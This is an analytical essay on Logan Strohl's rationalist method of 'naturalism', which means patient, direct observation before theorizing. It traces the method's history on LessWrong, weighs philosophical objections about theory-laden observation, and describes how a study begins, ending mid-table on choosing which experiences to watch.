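# Naturalism as a rationalist practice of patient, direct observation

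## What is naturalism in this sense, and where did it come from?

Naturalism, in the sense Logan Strohl gave the word, is a method of learning about something through patient, direct observation. A practitioner picks something they want to understand, often a habit of their own mind, and watches for it in daily life over weeks or months before settling on a theory. Strohl writes about and teaches rationality, which here means the skill of forming accurate beliefs and acting well on them. Most of the work on naturalism appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have tried since 2009 to develop that skill as a practical art.

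Strohl defines the method in one sentence: "Knowing the territory takes patient and direct observation." Strohl's *Intro to Naturalism* (2022) is a LessWrong sequence of eight linked essays whose only stated aim is to explain that sentence, more or less word by word.

"Territory" comes from the saying that the map is not the territory. The map is a person's beliefs and concepts, and the territory is the world they describe. In the opening essay of *Intro to Naturalism*, Strohl and Duncan Sabien, a fellow writer on rationality, illustrate the difference with constellations. Anyone who points out the Great Bear knows that there is no bear in the sky, only stars that people have grouped for convenience. Most concepts resemble their objects more closely than that, and people forget that they did any grouping. The essay's other example comes from a story in which a boy called Harry realises that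 he thinks of a rubber eraser as a single object with rules of its own, although no law of physics applies to erasers as such. Strohl and Sabien grant that this kind of shortcut rarely matters, except when a small error has serious consequences and the person has forgotten that they are using a concept.

Direct observation means attending to what one experiences on meeting a thing and keeping that experience separate from one's interpretation of it. Strohl describes three parts of any such meeting in a comment under Strohl's *Naturalism* (2022), the essay that closes the sequence. They are the territory, the person, and the sensation at the point of contact, and changing any of them changes the contact. Original seeing, a related term, means looking at a familiar thing in a way not dictated by what one already thinks about it.

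Patient observation means making many small, consistent efforts to observe over weeks or months. Strohl says it is more than waiting.

Strohl and Sabien warn readers that in the sequence they will offer no evidence for the defining sentence, answer no objections to it and name nothing that would change their minds, because saying clearly what they meant was already enough work. A year later, in *Introducing the Nuts and Bolts Of Naturalism*, Strohl (2023) gave a more practical definition: naturalism is the practice of behaving as though one believes the sentence. A person could therefore try the method while still doubting the claim behind it. In the same introduction, Strohl uses "story" to mean the account of a topic that a person already has, often without having stated it. In practicing the method, the person compares this story with what happens in daily life to find out whether it holds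 up.

### The other naturalism

Philosophers already used the word for views about what exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ontological naturalism as the view that everything in space and time is physical or made up of physical things. In *Real Naturalism*, the philosopher Galen Strawson gives his own version, which is that he doesn't think anything supernatural exists. Strohl's naturalism is a way of investigating and doesn't require any such belief, so someone who believes in ghosts could do a naturalist study of their own procrastination without contradicting themselves.

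In a later review of *Intro to Naturalism*, Strohl acknowledged that most LessWrong readers take "naturalism" to mean the denial of the supernatural and don't know the approach to biology that inspired the method. Strohl considered renaming the whole discipline. Raemon, a moderator of the forum, replied that the word had produced a "huh?" there too. LessWrong's *Naturalism* tag, which describes Strohl's framework, also includes a 2025 post by James Diacoumis making a functionalist case for machine consciousness, presumably because someone read the label in the philosophical sense.

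### What Strohl took from natural history

The biology in question is natural history, in which a naturalist goes to where an animal or plant lives and gets to know it there. Strohl describes it as knowing a few organisms deeply rather than sorting organisms into categories. Strohl's attachment to it is personal, and *Naturalism* recalls a childhood of hunting mushrooms, finding newts under logs and sketching the paths of Jupiter's moons beside a telescope.

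The idea that carries over best is the natural habitat. To know morel mushrooms, Strohl would go to a Midwestern forest in spring, at about the time the mayapples bloom, and look under an old hardwood tree where last autumn's leaves have partly rotted. Strohl then asks the reader to approach a problem of their own the same way, perhaps a place where their research is stuck. The reader considers where the problem is found, how they would notice that they had just encountered some part of it, and what small habit would bring them back to it often enough to see beyond their first impression.

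The habitat of a mental habit is usually a kind of moment. Defensiveness, for example, might occur in the half-second after a colleague points out a mistake, so a person who sits down in the evening to think about defensiveness is looking for it at the wrong time.

Raemon objected in the comments that the examples were all newts and dirt and sunshine, and that getting curious about newts looked like an inefficient way to make progress on JavaScript or machine learning. Strohl answered that the sentence applies to everything, and that AI alignment research was an eventual target of the work. Newts are still especially useful because it is "very hard to cheat" at them. A person can invent an interpretation of an opera overture and never find out that it is wrong, but someone who makes things up about a particular newt and then looks at it will soon notice the mismatch. Strohl compared a life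 spent entirely among designed things to life in a room lined with mirrors, and advised learning to look somewhere else first.

This answer explains why people would practice on things like newts better than it explains how the skill transfers. Observers can cheat much more easily when watching their own defensiveness than when watching a newt, because nobody else can see it and they have an interest in what they find.

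The model allows Strohl to manipulate the thing under study, which a strict reading of fieldwork might rule out. The 2023 essays on procedure include one on experimentation, after those on observing. When a reader wanted closer contact with artificial neural networks, Strohl proposed asking what the simplest possible network would be and then building it, and imagined an artificial neuron made of marbles, pipes and balanced buckets.

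### From noticing to naturalism

Strohl says the project began in 2013 with the question of what the existing art of rationality was missing. The early work was about noticing, which Strohl defines as a rapid shift of attention toward something at the moment it occurs. Noticing is necessary for trigger-action plans, a technique popular among rationalists in which a person decides in advance to do a specific thing when a specific cue appears. For example, the plan "When I reach for my phone in a conversation, I will put it back" fails if the person doesn't notice reaching for the phone. Strohl's old essays on noticing had a lasting effect on at least one reader, Raemon, who said they helped with learning to reflect on thought processes and improve them.

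Strohl regularly published close descriptions of experience on a personal blog, Agenty Duck, well before the practice had the name "naturalism". Posts from 2018 and 2019 cover how to smell, how discomfort feels during exercise, and what gratitude feels like (warmth in the chest, among other things). One concerns a slide in Indiana that Strohl photographed dozens of times. A 2021 post, which appears near *Investigating Fabrication* (2021) on the blog, explains that after Strohl had slowly circled the slide with a camera, the word "slide" had come to feel like a brusque summary of it, which is a small example of original seeing.

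Strohl also did some work for the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning. *All of LoganStrohl's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's running record of Strohl's comments, mentions a text called "How To Think Of Things" that Strohl wrote for the center. It is hard to tell from that how much the center shaped naturalism, but in another comment in the same record, Strohl reports spending less effort on turning ideas into a unit for next month's workshop and more on the slow progress that seemed worth having.

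That change of pace is the main difference between naturalism and noticing. Naturalism organises moments of noticing into a study that lasts weeks or months, with a record that the observer can search for patterns no single moment would show. Strohl supports this study with a five-minute check-in each day, a small notebook in a back pocket, and some blocks of time for designing exercises. The taught version has taken about three months, and Strohl says that consistent habits of observation are the entire curriculum. Without patience, direct observation gives a person "something like a bag of tricks", mental motions that they make when it is convenient and enjoyable and omit when they most need them.

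Another exchange in Strohl's comments, about confusion, shows a further difference. Raemon had once claimed that there are very few opportunities to practise noticing confusion, and estimated catching it a couple of times a week. Strohl suggested looking around the room for three instances of something like a tiny, quiet confusion, then describing precisely how confusion differs from surprise, then sketching a taxonomy of confusing experiences and asking what it left out. Raemon tried the first step and immediately found some, such as why a plant was wiggling (because of a fan) and why the light scattered as it did. Raemon had studied the scattering of light at school, but the answer that came to mind explained less than it had seemed to. Strohl's suggestions made the category "confusion" itself something to investigate, whereas somebody who is only practising noticing takes the category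 as given and tries to catch instances of it. Raemon remained partly unsatisfied, since the confusions worth catching are those with something at stake, unlike the wiggling plant.

### The course, the sequences and the missing book

A remark in the 2022 essays suggests that Strohl chose the word "naturalism" around 2020. Strohl was using it publicly by 30 January 2021, when Agenty Duck linked to a LessWrong essay on "curiosity and naturalism" called "Catching the Spark". That spring Strohl advertised a month-long online course, "Original Seeing With a Focus On Life", which filled up. The announcement, *Study Nature With Me!* (2021), promised that the course would develop people's ability to learn about the living things around them without relying on someone else to say what was worth knowing.

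About two dozen people took the nature course in May and June 2021. Strohl was also using it to test a hunch about rationality, that people who completed it would be able to study their own minds, or nearly anything else, the way a naturalist studies nature, without further guidance. In July Strohl called the preliminary feedback promising and said that more data was needed. This is weak evidence, because the participants had applied for the course, and Strohl's announcement included no figures or explanation of how anyone had checked whether the skills carried over to other subjects. The course was more important for developing the method. Strohl later thanked the participants for refining and crystallising much of the thinking behind it, and put a free solo version of the course online with money from the Long Term Future Fund, which also supported the writing that followed.

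A first worked example, *Investigating Fabrication*, appeared in November 2021. Sabien had written an essay on "fabricated options", which are choices that seem available but aren't, and Strohl reported on an attempt to learn to recognise them first-hand.

The worldview sequence appeared between 13 and 24 February 2022. Strohl wrote its one-sentence summary of naturalism at Sabien's insistence. The sequence on the procedure, *The Nuts and Bolts of Naturalism*, followed between 22 April and 25 May 2023. Strohl compared it to a very detailed syllabus and warned that nobody learns the violin from a book. Its last essay, Strohl's *Look At What's In Front Of You* (2023), restates the definition with a different emphasis, describing the method as a way to become aware of experiences that were available all along but that people's preconceptions had inclined them to discard.

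Strohl's *The Sense Of Physical Necessity* came third and gave a full demonstration of naturalism. It documents one study from start to finish, on "query hugging", the rationalist advice to stay close to the question at issue. The series began on LessWrong in February 2024 and reached its seventh part, *Experimentation* (Strohl, 2024), in March. Strohl offered it as reference material, to be consulted like a dictionary, and expected few people to read it for interest.

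The three sequences were meant to lead to a fourth work that would synthesize them. In the review of *Intro to Naturalism*, written after the procedure came out and before the demonstration did, Strohl called this work the actual goal of the project and described it as a comprehensive practical guide, perhaps a book, "as yet untitled (and unfunded)". It would reverse the order of publication and start from concrete demonstrations, since Strohl had begun with the most abstract part only because it was the only part that had proved possible to write. It would also be narrower, with a focus on the version of the method that people apply to their own thinking, which Strohl understood best, though Strohl could imagine versions for alignment research or metallurgy. Strohl also suspected that the word "patient" covered too much, and wanted to explain it again alongside the virtues it seems to oppose,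 such as decisiveness and rapid iteration.

The synthesis doesn't seem to have appeared. The posts listed on Agenty Duck include no announcement of it, and the latest, from 1 January 2026, says that Strohl now writes on Substack, a newsletter service, with no fixed topic. Reletter's directory entry for that newsletter, *Logan's Substack*, counted 22 issues in the spring of 2026. The four most recent titles concern seasonal depression, ketamine therapy, theism and smartphones. The other 18 issues could include a post on naturalism, but there would probably be more evidence of a finished book.

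Strohl's smartphone essay, *My Unplugging*, at least shows that the habit continued after the project ended. It describes two and a half months with a basic phone and never uses the word "naturalism". Strohl treats each awkward moment, such as having to study a paper map before leaving the house, as a chance to learn how a life depends on being connected. Strohl hasn't yet decided what to do about the phone.

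## Why observe before theorizing, if observation already depends on theory?

Strohl and Sabien chose not to argue for the sentence that defines naturalism, so readers have to assemble the argument themselves from the explanations in *Intro to Naturalism*. It goes roughly like this:

1. People come to most topics with concepts they already hold, and they get answers from those concepts that seem more exact than they are.
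2. The concepts also affect what people look for and what they disregard.
3. So a person who has a wrong concept, and only reasons with it, may never come across the evidence against it.
4. Close contact with the thing itself can turn up that evidence, because the thing behaves as it does whatever anyone expects.
5. One look is rarely enough, because people tend to see again what they saw the first time.
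6. Therefore, someone who wants to know a thing should observe it closely and repeatedly before settling on a theory of it.

"Know" has a demanding meaning here. Strohl's example is water. Most people can state facts about it, recognise it by its sound and feel, and predict what will happen to a beer bottle left in the freezer overnight, and many can swim. Strohl calls this combination deep mastery and suggests that experienced drivers have it with driving. One reader wondered whether most Americans had observed driving patiently and directly, or had only practised it for a long time. Another said they would start learning biology from textbooks, not by staring at their dog. The conclusion is therefore more plausible for familiarity and practical skill than for facts, which people can get from a book.

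### Why a wrong concept can last

The opening essay illustrates premise 1 with the saying that a man with one watch knows what time it is, and a man with two is never sure. Someone with a single watch reads an exact time and can't tell from the watch whether it is three minutes slow, so they easily forget that they only know roughly what time it is. (The example is probably Sabien's, since Strohl's acknowledgments in *Naturalism* suggest that Sabien wrote most of the essay.)

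The saying about two watches supports asking a second expert as much as it supports observation, because the owner discovers a problem by comparing the watches with each other, without checking either against the sun. *The Territory* (2022), Strohl's essay on what maps are for, recommends asking other people what they think and reading their books. But comparing sources can miss an error they share, just as two watches will agree if their owner set both by the same slow clock.

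To support premise 2, Strohl borrows a scene in which Sherlock Holmes asks Watson how many steps lead up to their rooms. Watson has climbed them hundreds of times but doesn't know, while Holmes knows there are seventeen. Strohl guesses that Watson took in a few impressions early on, formed a concept of the stairs, and has since noticed only enough to recognise that he is about to climb them. Like a constellation drawn over a few stars, such a concept becomes harder to see past with use. Strohl doesn't know how many steps lead to Strohl's own living room either, and doesn't think it matters. This kind of familiarity matters more when it is a parent's familiarity with how they make requests of their child.

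*The Territory* also describes a time when Strohl got lost in a national park. Strohl held the trail map upright and tried to follow its lines, looking at it more often as the worry grew. Then Strohl got tired and lowered the map, saw a creek to the left and a steep hill ahead, and realised that the blue line represented the creek and the contour lines represented the hill. Strohl found the car soon afterwards. The story shows that someone can consult a good account of a place so anxiously that they stop checking where they are. It doesn't show that wrong concepts mislead people, because the map was accurate.

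Strohl's experience with a kitten best illustrates premise 4. Strohl had believed for years that cats love small pieces of fresh chicken, beef or seafood, and the same claim appeared on several websites. Then Strohl adopted a kitten, Adagio, who spat out chicken, steak and shrimp. Reading more about cats might never have revealed this, since the websites may well have been right about cats in general. After this, Strohl began to test expectations by asking how easily you would find out if they were wrong. If you only imagine feeding a cat, you will imagine it eating, but if you hold out a piece of chicken, you find out in seconds whether it does.

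Premise 5 introduces patience, which Strohl divides into tenacity (coming back again and again), openness (observing without being desperate for an answer), and thoroughness (looking from many sides). One of Strohl's examples is a woman who worried that she might be a narcissist and wanted a yes or a no. Strohl advised her to leave the question open for a while and look at what was going on. Strohl calls the woman's original approach "certainty seeking" and says it is often the right one, namely when a person has good reason to think they mostly understand the situation and only need to fill in details. This is a large concession, because it limits the argument to people who have some reason to doubt their concepts.

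Strohl's example of openness is less persuasive. On a country walk with no particular aim, Strohl saw a raven roll over in mid-air, and would never have set out to look for that. One reviewer replied that this was cool but didn't seem useful, and doubted that undirected attention would be as productive as directed attention. Strohl offers no comparison that would answer this doubt.

### The three parts of contact

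Strohl says that "close contact" has three parts (the territory, the person and the sensation where they meet), and that each comes in degrees. If the topic is arms, an actual arm is more present than a photograph of one, a photograph more than a memory, and a memory more than a description in a novel. The person can also be more or less present. Someone who spends a coffee date worrying about a disaster at work may learn almost nothing about the other person, despite an hour of conversation. Sensation can be dull, as when someone touches snow through gloves. An observer who isn't learning anything can therefore ask which of the three is lacking, since going somewhere else won't help a person who is distracted.

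Strohl doesn't think contact is ever perfect. Children who have learned that electrons repel each other sometimes poke a brother and insist, "I'm not touching you!" They are right in a sense, but poking him is still very different from pointing at him from three metres away. Strohl thinks experience is similar. Some processing always happens between a nerve signal and a sensation, but the feeling in a fingertip involves less of it than a plan to annoy one's brother does.

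In an early experiment, Strohl tried to reduce this processing. Strohl put a SIM card tool (the small metal pin that opens a phone's card tray) on a table, described it, and tried to let go of each interpretation. Strohl considered that its shadows might be painted on and that its point could be used to sow seeds. Strohl also predicted that it would taste sharp and metallic, then licked it and found the taste "calm, cool, perhaps lightly florid". The taste prediction was the most informative part because it could fail, whereas thinking of other uses for the tool loosened Strohl's concept of it without testing anything. Afterwards, Strohl used "territory" to mean whatever resists one's expectations and is made of something other than one's own perceptions and interpretations.

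Strohl has also tried to work out what it feels like to lower the map. During a dull poetry lecture in college, Strohl saw spider silk shimmering on a branch outside, and it seemed more real than anything else had in the previous month. Strohl tentatively guesses that things seem especially real when a person is engaged and isn't focused on their map. But a reader who analyses data described finding the raw numbers incomprehensible. The data felt real only after they found the right transformation and could see a mixture of a uniform and a normal distribution. So the feeling can come from more processing as well as less, and it isn't evidence that the observer has got anything right.

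### The bent straw

Strohl's clearest explanation of why this kind of observation should help with theorizing uses the example of a straw in a glass of water. Someone seeing this for the first time might notice that the straw looks bent where it enters the water. They could ask, "Why do straws bend when you stick them in water?" Or they could ask why straws in water look bent to them.

Someone who asks why a straw bends in water has already accepted that it does, so they will look for something that acts on the straw. They might suppose that water softens it or pushes it sideways. Someone who asks why the straw looks bent has accepted only that it looks that way, so the cause could be in the straw, in the eye, or in whatever passes between them, including light. Strohl therefore expects this person to arrive sooner at an explanation that involves light. The correct explanation is that light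 changes direction as it leaves the water, which makes the submerged part of the straw appear to be somewhere it isn't.

The better question only gets the person started. They could stare at the bend all afternoon without learning which candidate is right, but if they run a finger down the straw, they will feel that it is straight. Here, getting more information about the straw matters more than looking more closely at the experience.

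The example also relies on already knowing that the straw is straight. Some straws have a flexible joint and really are bent, and for someone holding one of those, asking "why does it look bent to me?" is an unnecessary step. The advice helps when the appearance is misleading, which people usually don't know in advance. Strohl answers that everything is like the straw to some degree, and that rationality has far more bent straws than most other fields of study. Much of the practical case for naturalism depends on this claim, which Strohl supports only with experience of the field.

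### Does this study the world or one's own mind?

Strohl came up with the straw in reply to an early reader of the 2023 essays. A draft had said it was time to start observing the world, which confused the reader because the exercises seemed to be about observing one's reactions to it. Raemon made a similar complaint when the essay came out. Raemon wrote that a good art of rationality should involve contact with things other than one's mind, but that the main example was about how a person forms beliefs.

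Strohl replied that nobody can observe the world separately from their reactions to it. When people look at a cup, they just point their eyes at it and are aware of whatever they experience as a result, whether or not they know that what they are observing is a reaction. If they know, they will find it easier to suppose that the cup differs from their experience of it, and their beliefs about cups will depend less on themselves and more on cups. Strohl also pointed out that the observing happens during ordinary activity rather than in an armchair, for example while fixing wire mesh to a frame as a more skilled builder looks on.

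Sabien replied with an analogy to light. We see an object through the photons that bounce off it, but we don't say we are studying photons when we look at it. Sabien thinks naturalists likewise attend to their perceptions and emotions to learn about whatever caused them.

These replies work well for cups and straws. We can learn about an object from photons because light bounces off things in regular ways, and because we can check what we see by touching the object or asking someone else to look. Reactions such as tension or boredom are much less regular. Someone who feels tense whenever a certain colleague speaks might be responding to the colleague, to a bad night's sleep, or to a memory of somebody else, and a careful record of the tension won't by itself show which. So Strohl and Sabien show that we can learn about the world only through our reactions, but not that attending to those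 reactions will teach us about it.

Strohl accepted part of this. Strohl wrote that electromagnetism is "way easier" to study by this method than a habit of thought, because electromagnetism is less entangled with the tools for studying it. Strohl wanted everybody to begin with the nature course for the same reason. Raemon found the explanation reasonable, but still wasn't sure what the 2023 essays were meant to focus on.

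### Can anyone observe without a theory?

Philosophers object more generally that there is no observation without theory. Karl Popper recalled in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that he once told physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper argued that observation is always selective, and that people need an interest or a problem before they can begin.

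Strohl can agree with most of this. Naturalists choose a question and a kind of experience to watch for, and Strohl describes openness as a canvas that a person carries to a place they have picked on purpose. But the person picks that place using concepts they already have. If premise 2 is true, it therefore applies to naturalists too, and a bad concept could lead them to watch the wrong thing for weeks.

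N. R. Hanson's objection in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) is harder to accommodate. Hanson imagined Johannes Kepler, who believed that the Earth turns, watching the dawn with Tycho Brahe, who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth. He argued that in an important sense they don't see the same thing, because what each man knows organises his seeing from the start and isn't an interpretation he adds afterwards. If so, Strohl's image of interpretation as a blanket draped over events is misleading, because interpretation may not be a separate layer that an observer can remove.

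One of Strohl's own examples raises this difficulty. In the Ponzo illusion, two lines of equal length lie across a picture of converging railway tracks, and the upper line looks longer. Strohl says that viewers who set aside their expectations about distance come into closer contact with the image and can see that the lines are equal. One reader replied that the raw observation is that the upper line looks longer, and that we infer from geometry that the lines are equal. Another reader could see the lines as equal by ignoring the tracks, which seemed to reduce the reader's contact with the picture. The same reader could also do it by imagining that the lines were magnets hovering one above the other, an added interpretation that made the perception more accurate.

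The opening essay only claims to seek "(relatively) unfiltered" observation. I think this weaker claim survives if "relatively" means that some observations depend less than others on the particular belief in question. The blanket suggests instead that experiences closer to raw sensation are more accurate, but the Ponzo illusion is a counterexample. A viewer can measure the lines with a ruler. That measurement depends on the theory that rulers keep their length when moved, but not on any theory about railway tracks. Adagio's owner needs concepts like "cat" and "chicken" to describe what happened at the food bowl, but those concepts don't determine whether the chicken ends up on the floor.

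Even an observation that is neutral in this way may not decide between theories. Kepler and Tycho could each record the height of the Sun above the horizon every minute and end up with identical notes, and both would still hold the theories they started with.

Benya, a reader who works on AI alignment, came to a similar view by asking about mathematics. Benya's best work seemed to consist of comparing parts of Benya's own map, with no obvious observation. Mathematicians also get surprised when they do a proof in their heads. Einstein was reportedly so sure of general relativity that he said he would have felt sorry for God if the astronomers' measurements had contradicted it, even though he had very little evidence favouring it over Newton's theory. If all of this happens in the map, reasoning can sometimes expose a wrong concept, and premise 3 is too strong.

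Strohl replied that mathematics obviously is contact with the territory. Sabien suggested that it is a map that fits the territory unusually closely. Benya later proposed a definition to cover these cases: a person observes when they check their expectations against something that has a reasonable chance of correcting them. Someone who works out from a detailed drawing how a set of gears must turn would then count as observing the gears. Strohl thought this sounded a lot like the test with the cat.

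Benya's definition is an improvement, but it makes Strohl's defining sentence less distinctive. "Knowing the territory takes observation" now means something like "knowing the territory takes exposure to correction", which Popper would have readily accepted. There is still a reason to look at the actual gears, since the drawing could be inaccurate and nobody could discover that by thinking harder about it.

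### Orderly research without a settled theory

The historian of science Friedrich Steinle has shown that researchers can proceed in an orderly way without starting from a hypothesis to test, though Popper's story might seem to imply that they should start with one. In "Entering New Fields" (1997), he describes what he calls exploratory experimentation, which tends to occur when researchers have no well-formed theory of a subject or don't trust the concepts they have. They systematically vary many conditions, find out which ones make a difference, and look for stable rules. Often they have to invent new concepts to state those rules.

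One of Steinle's cases is André-Marie Ampère's work in 1820, just after the discovery that an electric current deflects a compass needle. Ampère placed needles in different positions around a wire. Using an instrument he built to cancel the effect of the Earth's magnetism, he found that the needle settled at right angles to the wire. He wasn't testing a theory of why this happened, and existing ideas about magnets, which were about attraction and repulsion, didn't describe the needle's behavior well.

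Ampère's work wasn't free of theory either. He needed the concepts of a needle and a current, and he had to suspect that the Earth was interfering. But he didn't need a settled explanation of the effect, which is the kind of theory Strohl wants people to postpone. This makes Steinle's account the best precedent for naturalism in this debate, though an imperfect one. Ampère changed the conditions and watched an instrument that others could watch too. For the first weeks of a study, Strohl's students mostly wait for an experience to occur and then record it, and nobody else can check whether they recorded it correctly.

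The defensible version of the argument is narrower than Strohl's sentence. When people have some reason to distrust the concepts they bring to a topic, they should look at the thing many times, in ways that could show those concepts to be wrong, before they commit to an explanation. Their observations can depend on theory, as long as they don't depend on the belief in doubt. Two premises remain open. Experiments are needed to test whether an early hypothesis makes people miss other findings. And premise 4 is weakest for the topics Strohl cares about most, because someone who is wrong about their own motives may never get evidence as clear as a piece of chicken on the floor.

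## How does a naturalist study begin and choose what to watch?

A person who accepts that they should observe before theorizing still has to choose what to observe, using concepts they may have reason to distrust. Strohl handles this in two stages. The person first gets curious about a topic and loosens their usual way of thinking about it. Then they guess which of the thousands of experiences in an ordinary day would teach them the most.

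### Five places to start

In *Getting Started With Naturalism* (2023), Strohl describes five ways to begin and says any of them will do, as will one the reader invents, as long as it leads to original seeing and a clear sense of curiosity.

Strohl's own studies usually begin with a log. For a week, the observer makes a short note whenever something seems related to the topic. Someone interested in being a good parent might write, "Kid crying on tram, mom said stop. Should she?" At the end of the week, they read the notes back, look for whatever seems important, confusing or exciting, and carry on until they know what interests them. A log suits people who suspect something matters but can barely say what it is. It needs no preparation, but it needs a habit of noticing things and writing them down.

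People without that habit can practice on something neutral for a day or a week. Strohl recommends smells, but yellow cars or people in hats would also do. The stimulus should be concrete, carry no emotional charge and turn up several times a day. Each time it does, the person taps a leg or thinks "I noticed a smell!", because it is easy to notice something without realising it. Once this feels familiar, they go back and choose another starting place for their real topic.

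The month-long nature course is a longer version of the same practice. Strohl compares it to lifting light weights to learn good form before trying heavy ones. It suits people who want to master the method and can spend a month on plants and animals before they turn to whatever is bothering them. Strohl concedes this may be too much to ask.

At the other extreme, a few people can skip all of this. Strohl's example is somebody who had found the economic idea of comparative advantage useful and wanted to recognise it in other parts of life. They knew what they wanted to study, they were curious rather than desperate, and Strohl saw no sign that they were deeply confused about it. Readers working alone will find the last condition hard to check, because people who are deeply confused about something often don't know it.

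The remaining option is an orientation procedure that Strohl published as *Catching the Spark* (2021). It suits people who have only a vague interest ("Something about forecasting, maybe?") and people who know what they want to fix but aren't curious about it. Strohl thinks almost everyone should try at least part of it, but admits it can be a slog to do alone.

Strohl expects people to alter whichever option they pick, and quotes Sabien's story from the Center for Applied Rationality handbook to explain why. In the story, the US Air Force measured about four thousand pilots to find out why its standard cockpit fit so badly, and none was close to average on all ten of the most relevant measurements. Strohl's instructions are also average versions that probably won't fit anyone exactly.

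### From a vague interest to a question

*Catching the Spark* has three parts, which Strohl calls articulating stories, squinting at stories and choosing your quest. Strohl's study of courage is one of the examples that appear in all three.

To articulate a story, the person brings the topic to mind and looks for a "felt sense" of it, which is philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin's term for a bodily feeling that a person can't yet put into words. They try out words and images, keep the ones that seem to fit, and work them into a short statement that could be true or false. The courage study began when Strohl watched a video of a ten-year-old playing the drums. The boy sang along and twirled his sticks during the long wait for the drum part, time Strohl would have spent frozen and sweating. Strohl felt admiration and envy. After several days of thinking about this, Strohl arrived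 at the story that being "myself, in the world I find myself in" would require learning courage.

To squint at the story, the person lists the assumptions in it, including those that seem too obvious to write down. Strohl's list included "Courage is learnable" and "Courage is a thing". The person then puzzles over some of the assumptions, notices which ones interest them, and writes down the questions that come up. Listing assumptions is a way to find the parts of a concept that has come to feel like a single thing. For example, when Strohl learned the alphabet song, L, M, N and O seemed to be one letter, "elemeno".

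To choose a quest, the person returns to the original feeling and imagines investigating each question in turn. A good quest is one they can start soon and that could change how they think about the whole topic. Strohl's shortlist for courage contained "What kind of a thing is courage?", "What does it mean to be myself?" and "What happens when I'm afraid?" Strohl chose the question about fear because it was obvious where to look. This is the most useful step in the example, because a person can wait for fear to occur and observe it, which they can't do with the nature of courage.

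The whole procedure can take just 25 minutes. For two further examples, Strohl spent five minutes on each step: the story, the assumptions, the puzzling, the questions and the choice of quest.

The courage example explains the steps well, but it isn't good evidence that they work. Strohl had no notes from the squinting stage and reconstructed it from memory in a slightly different form. Strohl suspected that later views had influenced the reconstruction, and by then already knew that fear had been productive to watch.

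### Why Strohl puts curiosity before fixing the problem

Many people come to naturalism because they want to stop doing something, such as procrastinating or losing their temper. Strohl asks them to set that aim aside for a while and become curious about how the thing works.

*Catching the Spark* argues that curiosity depends less on having the right concept at the start than problem solving does, because a curious person compares their perceptions with one another. Someone solving a problem decides what to do by comparing the world as it is with the world as they want it, and this won't help if they have defined the problem using a bad concept. Suppose a man wants to stop being lazy in the evenings and keeps giving himself stricter schedules. If he actually stalls because he can't tell what the first step of a task is, a stricter schedule won't fix that, and he may conclude that he is even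 lazier than he thought. Strohl guesses that this is usually what has happened when someone repeatedly fails to solve the same problem. Duty and ambition have the same weakness, according to Strohl, because a person has to know what their duty is, or which skill they want, before they can pursue it.

They still depend on it somewhat. If the man gets curious, he will start with his "laziness" and watch the moments he already calls lazy. Trying to fix things also has an advantage over curiosity, because a fix can fail. Three weeks of missed schedules are evidence against his theory, if he is willing to treat them that way. So the argument supports postponing the fix until he has looked at what happens in the evenings, but it doesn't show that problem-solving is a poor way to learn.

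Strohl later became less confident in the emphasis on curiosity. In a review written while preparing the 2023 sequence, Strohl called the essay's framing about 50% inaccurate. Strohl had guided several people through naturalist studies and found, more than a month into them, that there were still preconceptions to clear away. Strohl then developed the procedure mainly to clear them away at the beginning, and the curiosity was closer to a side effect. If that is right, the man in the example benefits mostly from questioning the word "lazy", and his motive for questioning it matters less than the essay suggests.

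### What makes an experience worth watching

Once a person has a quest, they look for what Strohl calls a fulcrum experience, a set of sensations that would change how they relate to the topic if they observed it closely. In the courage study, this was fear. Strohl had tacitly assumed that being courageous meant doing things one is afraid to do. After watching fear closely and noticing a range of mental reactions to it, Strohl gave up that assumption and came to think that courage depends less on which actions a person takes than on where those actions come from and how they relate to the person's values.

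This shows that an observation can change a concept, but it's harder to say whether the change improved it. Strohl's new view implies that someone could act courageously without feeling much fear, and many people would disagree. Observing fear can't settle that disagreement, because it is partly about what the word "courage" should cover. The observations are better evidence for the smaller claim that Strohl's reactions to fear were more varied than the old concept allowed.

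The definition also means that nobody can be sure they have found a fulcrum experience until they have watched it and their thinking has changed. Strohl therefore treats the search as a series of guesses, and demonstrates this with another quest: "What leads me to form beliefs other than attempts to guess the truth?"

Strohl sets aside the obvious answer, motivated reasoning (the tendency to reason toward conclusions one would like to be true), and asks where to find the data. For a question about the dialects of Indiana, the data are in the conversation of people who grew up there. It is less clear where to look when the question is about beliefs, so Strohl looks for a reference experience, a remembered situation that can suggest what to watch for.

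Strohl recalls getting a bad grade on their first logic exam in college. Strohl was used to top marks, was frightened of anything resembling mathematics, and needed the course to major in philosophy. After class Strohl went to an empty chapel across the street to cry, thinking things like "I can't be a philosopher" and "I'll just have to drop this class." Looking back, Strohl thinks these beliefs formed mostly because believing them seemed likely to bring some relief. This suggests that the data may be found in attempts to relieve psychological discomfort.

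Strohl lists several candidates, including arguments on the internet, receiving criticism, and reasoning while other people watch. To compare them, Strohl puts each into the sentence "If only I really understood what was happening in the moments when __!" and checks whether it brings a feeling of possibility.

"Attempts to relieve psychological discomfort" are still hard to notice during everyday activity, so Strohl looks for a more recognizable cue. Strohl first recalls the afternoon in the chapel and the feeling of the mind "writhing, reaching, and contorting". That was an unusually bad day, and nothing so intense is likely to happen in the coming week. For a milder example, Strohl looks for the closest thing to that feeling in the present moment, while writing the essay, and finds a quiet reaching for the next words and some restlessness, which Strohl keeps trying to ignore by sipping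 water and shifting in the chair. A typical case probably falls somewhere between these two experiences, so Strohl decides to watch for ignoring something, running away from something, and reaching.

Strohl points out that "attempts to avoid psychological discomfort" by forming beliefs is nearly another name for motivated reasoning. After several steps designed to avoid existing theories, the search has returned to the theory it set aside. That may be because the theory is correct, or because someone who knows the theory tends to recall memories that fit it. Strohl defends the new description as one that comes from the inside. This does make it more useful, since "reaching" can prompt someone to pay attention in the middle of a conversation and "motivated reasoning" usually can't, but it doesn't make the search independent of the theory.

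Strohl later refined the idea of a fulcrum experience with an analogy. Someone who wants to study newts follows a map toward a dot marked "breeding pool" until they feel water on their legs, and then looks for the spotted pattern of a newt's skin. The dot stands for the concept of psychological discomfort, the wet legs for a sensation that often occurs near the important one, and the spots for the fulcrum experience itself. "Reaching" may be only a nearby sensation, in which case it is a cue for Strohl to look for the fulcrum experience, not the experience itself.

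### Choosing among the candidates

Strohl advises watching for no more than three experiences at once, and gives three reasons for preferring one candidate to another.

| Choose an experience that is | Strohl's example | Benefit | Cost |
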